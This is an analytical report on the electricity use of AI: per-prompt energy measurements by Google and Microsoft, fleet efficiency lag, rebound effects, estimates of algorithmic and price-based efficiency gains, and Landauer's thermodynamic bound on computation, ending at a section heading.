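IEA figures show the same break. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* reports an IEA finding that total data-centre electricity demand grew 17% in 2025, about a third of the rate for AI-focused sites. Mytton reports that the IEA projects US data centres will use 426 TWh in 2030, a third below Berkeley Lab's projection of 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips operators will install. Their model doesn't include limits on grid power, so the 649 TWh is an estimate of what operators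 would use if the grid could supply it.

### Google's measurements

Until 2025 no large AI company had published detailed measurements of the energy it used to answer prompts. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that run Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and divided their energy use by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds.

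| Component | Energy per median prompt (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 0.02 | 8% |

The total leaves out model training, data storage, users' devices and the networks that carry prompts to the data centre. The choice of what to count makes a large difference. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, gives 0.10 Wh.

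Google also reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Better models account for a factor of 23 and better use of the machines for a factor of 1.4. The model improvements include activating only part of a large model for each prompt, storing numbers in fewer bits, and training small models to imitate larger ones (distillation).

The 33-fold fall does not mean that a fixed task came to need 33 times less energy, because Google changed its models during the year and its way of finding the median can exaggerate the effect. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and take the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. If a small model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the reported median drops to that model's average, even though few prompts have moved. They don't report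 how much of the fall came from such shifts. The factor of 1.4 is a better guide to how much more Google got out of its installed machines.

### Microsoft's estimates for short and long queries

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, reached a similar figure by a different method. The team, all Microsoft employees, simulated large models on H100 servers using public benchmarks and typical power draws rather than Microsoft's own records. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median query used 0.31 Wh, and half of all queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Some widely quoted estimates were 4 to 20 times too high, mainly because they assumed that servers handle one request at a time.

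These figures are for short answers of about 300 tokens. For answers of about 5,000 tokens, typical of models that reason at length before replying, the median rose to 3.91 Wh. The version published in *Joule* attributes the increase to long queries generating more tokens and to servers handling fewer of them at once. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of all queries were long, total energy use would more than double, and long queries would account for about 60% of it.

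The team also estimated how much further energy per query could fall using methods already in use or close to it:

| Source of the saving | Range of estimates | Used in the cautious total | Used in the optimistic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5 to 10× | 2.5× | 4× |
| Serving software and routing | 1.5 to 5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| Chips and data centres | 1.5 to 2.5× | 1.5× | 2× |
| Combined | – | about 8× | 20× |

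Hardware contributes the least to Microsoft's projected savings. Most would come from smaller models, better serving software and sending easy questions to models that use less energy, and these savings count only if the answers remain as good. Companies that have already adopted these methods have less left to gain. Google, for example, lists distillation, shorter number formats and drafting several tokens at once among its past improvements, while Microsoft counts all three as future savings.

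### What the per-prompt figures leave out

A service's total energy use depends on the average energy per query, not the median. If 90 short queries use 0.31 Wh each and 10 long ones use 3.91 Wh each, the median is 0.31 Wh but the average is 0.67 Wh. If the long queries then became twice as long, the median would not change. Google chose the median because a few prompts with very high energy use would distort the average. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but those prompts matter a great deal for power supply.

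Short chatbot queries also account for very little of AI's power use. Microsoft estimates that a billion of them a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average draw of 30 megawatts. Ten billion a day, roughly the number of web searches, would draw about 300 megawatts. That is 1% of the 30 gigawatts needed to run every AI chip sold by the end of 2025. Even if operators used only half of that capacity on average, nearly all the electricity must go to other uses, such as training, research experiments, long reasoning, agents, images and video.

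Agents are the hardest of these to estimate. Microsoft's main simulation assumes prompts of 500 tokens, whereas half the requests in SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions had more than 88,000. Oviedo and colleagues say that processing very long prompts would use substantially more energy than their model allows for, though reusing stored results would offset much of the increase. Their model also excludes the tools that agents run, such as web searches and tests of new code. Mytton notes that this work runs mostly on ordinary processors, and quotes Amazon telling investors in 2026 that agents were driving "massive CPU demand". As agents spread, AI chips may receive a smaller share of each facility's power.

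### How quickly a fleet takes on new efficiency

The average efficiency of a fleet lags behind that of the best chips on sale. Suppose the power supply is fixed, operators re-equip one fifth of it each year, and new chips improve by 40% a year. Just after a purchase, a fifth of the power goes to the newest chips, a fifth to chips that are 1.4 times less efficient, and so on back through five years. Relative to the newest chips, the fleet's average efficiency is:

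**(1 + 1/1.4 + 1/1.4² + 1/1.4³ + 1/1.4⁴) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.57**

By the next purchase, the best chips have improved by another 40% and the figure has dropped to 0.41. It averages 0.48 over the year, so the fleet is about two years behind the newest chips.

Replacing chips sooner reduces this lag, but at a steep cost:

| Age at replacement | Average efficiency relative to newest chips | Gain over five-year replacement | Yearly purchases relative to five-year replacement |
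|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 48% | – | 1× |
| 3 years | 63% | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 2 years | 73% | 1.5× | 2.5× |
| 1 year | 85% | 1.75× | 5× |

Even if operators could replace the whole fleet at every instant, the gain would be only about twofold, or 1.8-fold if chips improve by 30% a year. Faster replacement does not change the long-run growth rate, because the fleet can improve only as fast as new chips do.

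Today's fleet is younger than this calculation assumes, because operators have been adding chips so quickly. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, chips sold in 2022 made up less than a tenth of the rated power of all chips sold from the start of 2022 to September 2024. Computing per rated watt across these chips rose by about a third in 2023, as buyers moved from the A100 to the H100. It rose only about 6% in the next nine months, when most of Nvidia's customers were still buying H100s or the closely related H200. Buyers switched quickly once better chips were available. By January 2026, the B300, released in 2025, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

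This rapid renewal would stop if the power supply stopped growing. In a fleet whose power has doubled every year and whose chips last five years, about half of the power goes to chips less than a year old and only 3% to those due for retirement. If operators kept each chip for its full five years, retirements would free only 3% of the power supply for new chips in the first year and 6% in the second. To keep the fleet improving at anything like its previous pace, operators would have to retire working chips early.

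There is little sign yet of operators retiring AI servers early to save power. Smith and colleagues assume an average life of five years for AI servers, in line with market analysts. They cite reports of chips lasting only one to three years in some deployments, but these concern early failures, and other operators have run AI servers for more than five years. Operators have also been keeping ordinary servers longer, with the average life rising from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 in 2023. This evidence doesn't show what operators would do under a binding power limit, since those who are short of chips have good reason to keep old ones running. In Smith and colleagues' model, cutting the average life of AI chips from five years to four, with purchases unchanged, lowers total US data-centre electricity use in 2030 by 9%, a moderate saving.

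### Whether efficiency raises demand

If computing per watt across the fleet rose by 30% to 40% in the year to mid-2026, the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity roughly doubled the power needed to run all the chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, which would then be about 2.4-fold per watt. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI support the 30% to 40% range. The company tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, by these estimates, while its computing grew about fourfold each year, so its computing per watt rose by about a third a year.

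These increases came before Nvidia's Rubin chips had much effect, since Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recognised no sales of them by July 2026. AI's power needs kept rising quickly despite these gains in useful work per watt.

The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar pattern in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because cheaper steam power was worth using in many more places. Suppose efficiency doubles and the price of a computation halves as a result. If people then do 1.5 times as much computing, energy use falls by a quarter, rather than by the half it would have fallen if they had done the same amount. Economists call the lost saving the rebound effect. If people do three times as much computing, energy use rises by half, which is the Jevons effect.

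Rising energy use does not prove that the Jevons effect is occurring, since demand might have grown anyway because models became more useful or companies were competing to train better ones. In that case, AI would be using even more electricity without the efficiency gains, whereas if the Jevons effect is responsible, it would be using less without them because many of today's uses would be too expensive.

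The evidence fits both explanations. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But the models also improved, so lower prices cannot explain all of the increase in use. For training, independent demand seems the better explanation, because developers enlarge their runs to make models more capable. Lower electricity bills are also unlikely to have had much influence, since energy costs little compared with chips. But software savings also reduce the number of chips needed for each task, so they have probably made long agentic tasks affordable that few people would have paid for at earlier prices.

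If the power supply is fixed, total electricity use could not rise under either explanation. If demand were strong, operators would use all the power they saved for more computing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a computing shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents that handle long contexts. Epoch expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, while companies may put more effort into serving models efficiently. Smaller models could still improve quickly, because better training and serving methods soon bring them to the level of earlier frontier models.

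## Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, with about as much computation as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, yet the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports that this comparison implies a two- to fivefold fall each year in the computation needed for a given score. Even a twofold fall is much faster than the improvement in chips, which has been 30% to 40% a year. If software kept improving at that rate without more computing power, it would provide most of AI's growth on a fixed power supply.

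### How researchers estimate it

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. For a given level of performance, it equals:

**compute the old training method needs ÷ compute the new method needs**

One way to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency is to compare the training compute of models that reached the same score in different years. If a model from early 2023 reached the score with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and one from early 2025 needed only 5 × 10^23, efficiency rose 16-fold in two years, or fourfold per year. Few models have both a comparable score and a known training budget, so one unusual pair can badly skew the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a 240-million-fold improvement per year.

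Other researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data, and let efficiency grow with time:

**loss = E + A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β**

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and the fit determines A, B, α and β. Effective parameters and effective tokens are the actual numbers multiplied by a factor that grows every year, each with its own factor. If the factor for parameters grows 1.5-fold a year and the factor for tokens doubles, a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens would match one from the year before with 15 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the newer model needs 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and the older one 3.6 × 10^22, so efficiency triples in a year.

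This method can use models at every level of performance. Its weakness is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year.

### Estimates for training

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) applied the scaling-law method to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew nearly threefold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

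Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's review collects one by Aaron Scher, one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Becker, and a second one by Ho's own team, all from 2025:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, with updated data | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
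| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher | 16× (overall guess 20×) | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's overall guess, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because models soon reach the top score on any benchmark, so no single test covers many years. Whitfill also argues that treating all developers as equal could have badly distorted the 2024 estimate, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

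Most of these figures describe pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Few developers publish the compute they spend on post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason. Ho and Berg estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But these models write much longer answers, so they use more energy when they run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

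Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient to train, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Other possible explanations are better training data and improvements that help larger models more.

### Experiments on data and model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contribution of data by training models with different combinations of model-building recipe and training text. They used one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text ranged from OpenWebText, a small set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. They trained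 the models with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlap, so their joint effect is smaller than the factor of 44 that multiplying them would give. Patel and Han estimate the joint improvement at 1.57 times a year, or a factor of 15 over the period.

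This is about half the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found, but the experiment leaves out several sources of progress. The runs were too small to show improvements that matter mainly for large models, and Patel and Han didn't test better tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens), synthetic data or text written by experts. On the other hand, the gain from filtering may shrink in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Filtering also has a limit, because most of the collections are drawn from the same web archive.

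### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the changes behind the progress that Ho's team had measured, about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network that almost all language models now use, and undid its improvements one at a time. These ablation experiments covered activation functions, the encoding of word positions, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers.

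Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The LSTM was the standard language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Switching from an LSTM to a Transformer and adding all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains. Even with generous allowances from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

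The missing factor of several hundred probably comes from changes that save more computation at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, the largest with 20 to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage keeps growing because its loss falls faster as compute rises. By contrast, removing the post-2017 improvements from a modern Transformer left the rate at which its loss fell with compute almost unchanged, so those improvements reduce the computation needed by about the same factor at any scale.

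A second change of this kind is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Following the older advice takes little extra compute for small models, but the extra amount rises with model size.

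Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct most of the historical gain:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Older advice to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total gain is equivalent to a 2.1-fold improvement each year, but it is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The team did not test the effect of better data, which could explain some of the difference.

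The main weakness is the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude in compute for the LSTM. A small error in the measured slopes would greatly change the result, and an LSTM with better-tuned settings might have scaled better. The historical data also conflict with the experiments. Ho's team added changes in the scaling exponents, α and β, to their 2024 model and found that they contributed almost nothing. But the effect would be easy to miss in such noisy data, and the experiments compare the two architectures directly. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale therefore seems sound, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

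### What this implies if compute stops growing

If a method's advantage grows with scale, part of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from larger training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Over the same years, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63% a year, even with no further change in the algorithm. These figures imply that the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 2.2.

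The advantage would stop growing if compute stayed constant. If compute rose by 30% a year, about the rate at which chips become more efficient, the advantage would grow by 10% a year instead of 63%. Had training budgets stayed at their 2017 level, moving from the LSTM to a modern Transformer would have increased efficiency about 77-fold rather than well over 1,000-fold.

Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. A forecast for a fixed power supply should be based on growth relative to current methods, which a long historical trend can overstate.

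Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including energy limits, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Improvements that help only at large scale would also be harder to discover, which affects whether software research could continue on fixed compute.

Patel and Han's estimate of a 1.57-fold yearly gain comes closest to a measurement at constant compute, since they compared old and new methods on the same budgets. It may be too low for current systems because it excludes post-training. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and attributes this more to better data than to scale. New architectures could also bring gains without more compute, as the Transformer did at first. But the threefold yearly gain from 2012 to 2023 came while compute was growing rapidly, and developers could not count on it once that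 growth ended.

Some software improvements save energy without appearing in any of these estimates. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention in a Transformer, cuts training time and energy but doesn't reduce the number of operations. In the identity used for effective compute, it raises utilisation.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Efficiency in use is easier to observe because companies publish their prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents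 a question.

How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the capability is. They fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, the cost changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

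### From a price trend to an energy trend

Converting a price trend into an energy trend requires removing changes in profit margins and replacing the fall in hardware costs with the rise in hardware energy efficiency.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) did much of this for prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, to account for newer models writing longer answers, and considered only models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones. To remove profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can download and serve these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then adjusted for hardware costs falling by 30% a year.

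| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, without cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The bottom row is an estimate of the gain from software, which comes from better models, better training data and more efficient serving. Multiplying it by the 30% to 40% yearly gain in chips' energy efficiency implies that the energy needed to reach the same score falls by a factor of four to five each year.

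Margins had a large effect in mathematics, where prices fell 2.5 times as fast for all models as for open-weight models. On GPQA, the ratio was only 1.15. If margins changed similarly in Roodman and Bye's data, their 13-fold price trend would correspond to a roughly 5- to 11-fold annual fall in energy per task. The IEA's figure of at least tenfold per task is near the top of this range. Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt is well above it but does not refer to a fixed task.

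These energy estimates could be too high for several reasons. The confidence intervals for the software gain run from about 1.4 to 7.9 times a year. When *The Price of Progress* includes every open-weight model, not only those that improved on earlier ones, the GPQA price falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, also points out that users have not been paying the full cost, because investors have covered large losses at AI companies.

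Forecasts can count the gain from lower precision twice. Serving a model in 4 bits instead of 16 lowers its price and energy use, and the estimates above count that saving as a software gain. Much of the growth in chips' best available FLOP per joule also comes from shorter number formats, so multiplying the estimates by that growth would count the saving again. The 30% to 40% growth used here is close to the growth at fixed precision, so the overlap should be small.

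### Intelligence per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and Together AI, measured power directly instead of inferring it from prices. It tested more than 20 models small enough for a personal computer, with at most 20 billion active parameters per token. The newer models came from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families, and the older ones were Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The chips included Apple's M4 Max, several Nvidia workstation and data-centre GPUs, and AMD's MI300X.

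The models answered 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems, and about 38,500 questions from two tests of expert knowledge. For the ChatGPT prompts, another language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as one from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The software read the chips' own power sensors every 50 milliseconds. These readings can be off by 10% to 15%, and they exclude power used by the rest of the computer.

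The team defines intelligence per watt as the share of questions answered correctly, divided by average power. From 2023 to 2025 it rose 5.3-fold:

| Measure | Gain from models | Gain from hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per watt | 3.1× | 1.7× | 5.3× |
| Accuracy per joule | 3.1× | 5.9× | 18× |

When the power supply is fixed, accuracy per joule is more useful than accuracy per watt. A chip that draws the same power but answers twice as fast has the same accuracy per watt, even though it can answer twice as many questions a day. Accuracy per joule also reflects speed, which is why the hardware gain is much larger per joule than per watt.

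The model gain is the ratio of accuracy in 2025 (71.3% of questions) to accuracy in 2023 (23.2%). It is a poor guide to future growth because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy on the same questions can rise by at most another factor of 1.4. The price trends, by contrast, hold the score fixed and measure how the cost of reaching it falls. If a new model reached the old 23% with a hundredth of the energy, the model gain would not show the improvement.

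The hardware gain may not carry over to data centres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one question at a time, so faster memory helped more than it would in data centres, which batch requests. Even without batching, data-centre chips were at least 1.4 times as efficient per watt as personal computers running the same models.

### Capability per parameter

A smaller model that performs as well as a larger one saves energy. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a measure of this called capability density:

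**parameters a reference model would need for the same performance ÷ actual parameters**

A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts that a group fitted a trend to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months, or about 12-fold a year. The group acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's capability in absolute terms, so the trend depends on the chosen benchmarks.

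The doubling of model density every 3.5 months appears to hold for reasoning but not for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. At that rate of doubling, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but it rose by less than 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models use their parameters better for language and reasoning, but each parameter stores no more facts than before.

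Small models can replace large ones more easily in mathematics or coding than in work that requires broad knowledge, unless the small models can look facts up. Density also doesn't account for the length of answers. A small model that reasons through thousands of extra tokens can use more energy per question than a larger one that answers immediately.

### Cheaper capability and new capability

All these trends in use describe how quickly an existing capability becomes cheap. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* calls the training equivalent catch-up progress, and a commenter there argues that estimates of it tend to be too high. Catching up is still fast, since the best open models that run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

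Meanwhile, reaching a new level of performance has become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best available model on its benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Frontier models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

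The frontier depends on this spending more in some subjects than in others. With the cost of running the benchmark held constant, progress on GPQA was about half as fast, while progress in mathematics and software engineering slowed much less. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers, improved performance in mathematics and software engineering without directly making each answer more expensive.

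Small models often catch up by distillation from larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the student's training is counted, but the teacher had to be trained first, so producing the first student took 3% more computation in total than training BERT alone. Later savings can make up for the energy used to train the teacher if people use the student often enough or developers train many students from the same teacher.

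Distillation does much more to extend existing capabilities to more people and tasks than to advance the frontier. Ho points out that a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train can distil it into a cheaper one, but that this does not let the developer reach a higher capability with another 10^25 FLOP.

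## Landauer's bound and reversible computing

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's bound, and ordinary computers erase information constantly. The bound comes from thermodynamics, so it applies to every material and chip design. Today's best AI chips use millions of times as much energy per 8-bit operation as the bound seems to require, so this limit alone would leave room for decades of progress. However, conventional CMOS chips face a much nearer limit.

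### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer modelled a bit of memory as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the right well, wherever it started.

If the particle's position were known, a machine could reset the bit without losing energy. It would either leave the particle alone or push it over the barrier and recover the energy as it rolled down the other side. But a computer resets every bit the same way, whatever its value. Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest in the same well from both starting points. The laws of mechanics work in reverse, so running that push backward would have to take the particle from one starting point to two different endings.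 The procedure therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

The minimum amount of heat follows in four steps:

1. Before erasure, the bit is equally likely to be in either of two states. Afterwards, only one state is possible.
2. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The bit's entropy therefore falls from k ln 2 to zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
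4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this gives:

**kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit**

One joule therefore allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. The same argument applies to any logical step whose inputs cannot be worked out from its outputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

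Some philosophers and physicists have disputed the principle. One objection is that a computer running a fixed program follows a single path, so it never merges two states. In *Notes on Landauer’s principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell’s Demon* (2003), Charles Bennett replies that the heat depends on what the device is able to do, not only on the data it receives. A device that can merge two states first removes the barrier between them, which lets the bit spread into twice as much space, and then compresses it. The compression takes work even if the bit's value was never in doubt. Bennett, who was Landauer's colleague at IBM, accepts a different criticism, that the principle is in a sense only a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics.

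### Laboratory tests

Landauer's argument left open whether any real device could reach the minimum. The first direct test came half a century later, in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012). The experimenters built a memory from a silica bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second created two wells that trapped the bead.

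To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser for one second, which lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water past the bead so that the drag pushed it towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and the force on it, averaging over more than 600 cycles. Fast erasures released several times Landauer's bound. As the push became longer, up to tens of seconds, the average heat levelled off at the bound.

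The bead ended up in the wrong well in at least 5% of cycles, so erasure was incomplete. Landauer's bound is lower for incomplete erasure, at 0.37 kT for a 90% success rate compared with 0.69 kT for full erasure.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a barrier of 13 kT. They tracked a fluorescent particle with a camera and used electrodes to push it, every 10 milliseconds, as if it were in a double well. Extrapolating to very slow cycles, they found that full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control experiment, they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but left the particle free to settle in either well. This took only 0.05 kT, which is good evidence that the work in the first experiment came from erasing the bit rather than from manipulating the particle.

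Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, used a tiny vibrating cantilever instead of a particle in water. All 2,000 of their slow erasures succeeded, using an average of 0.70 kT each. Other groups have tested the bound with nanomagnets, an electrical circuit and a trapped ion.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing a bit stored in two unequal potential wells took less than kT ln 2 of energy. This does not contradict Landauer, whose derivation assumes that the two states have equal entropy.

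These measurements exclude the energy used by the lasers, cameras and computers that ran the experiments, which was vastly greater than kT. They show that the bound is correct and that a device can approach it, but they don't show that a useful computer could.

### Why practical erasure costs more

Memory needs an energy barrier high enough to stop heat from flipping its bits. The chance that thermal motion carries a bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. With a barrier of 8 kT, Bérut's bead would hop between wells about once every 3,000 seconds, which is far too often for a computer.

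Suppose a chip has 100 billion gates that each switch a billion times a second, and its designers will accept one thermal error a year. The gates switch about 3 × 10^27 times a year in total, and limiting them to one error requires an energy barrier of about 63 kT, or about 90 times Landauer's bound.

A high barrier does not have to waste energy. In the 2014 experiment, the barrier was 13 kT but erasure took only 0.71 kT, because the apparatus lowered the barrier gently before moving the particle. Standard CMOS chips, by contrast, discard all of a signal's energy every time they switch (Hänninen, Snider and Lent, 2014).

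Faster erasure releases more heat. In both the bead and the feedback-trap experiments, the heat above Landauer's bound was inversely proportional to the time taken. By Jun and colleagues' fit, erasing a bit in 15 seconds took about 2.1 kT, three times the bound. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (2021) attributes the extra heat in heavily damped memories, such as a bead in water, mainly to drag. In lightly damped ones, such as a cantilever in air, it comes mainly from the memory warming up.

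Light damping greatly reduces the extra energy needed to erase a bit quickly. The cantilever could erase a bit in a tenth of a second with only 10% more energy than the bound. *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023) finds that the minimum for very fast erasure in such a memory is kT, 44% above Landauer's figure. If the damping is too light, however, the memory stays warm after each erasure and the next one fails more often. For repeated erasures, *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) recommends moderate damping, at which the cantilever keeps vibrating for a few cycles after a disturbance. These devices are about a million times slower than a chip's transistors, so it is unclear how far the results apply to chips.

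Cooling a computer lowers the bound but does not save energy overall. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory that uses an estimated five times the bound to flip a bit at −269 °C, or about 4 kelvin. The bound is 72 times lower at that temperature than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would multiply the total energy use by 72, which cancels the gain exactly. Real refrigerators use more, and Amir notes that cooling considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

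### From erasures to FLOP per joule

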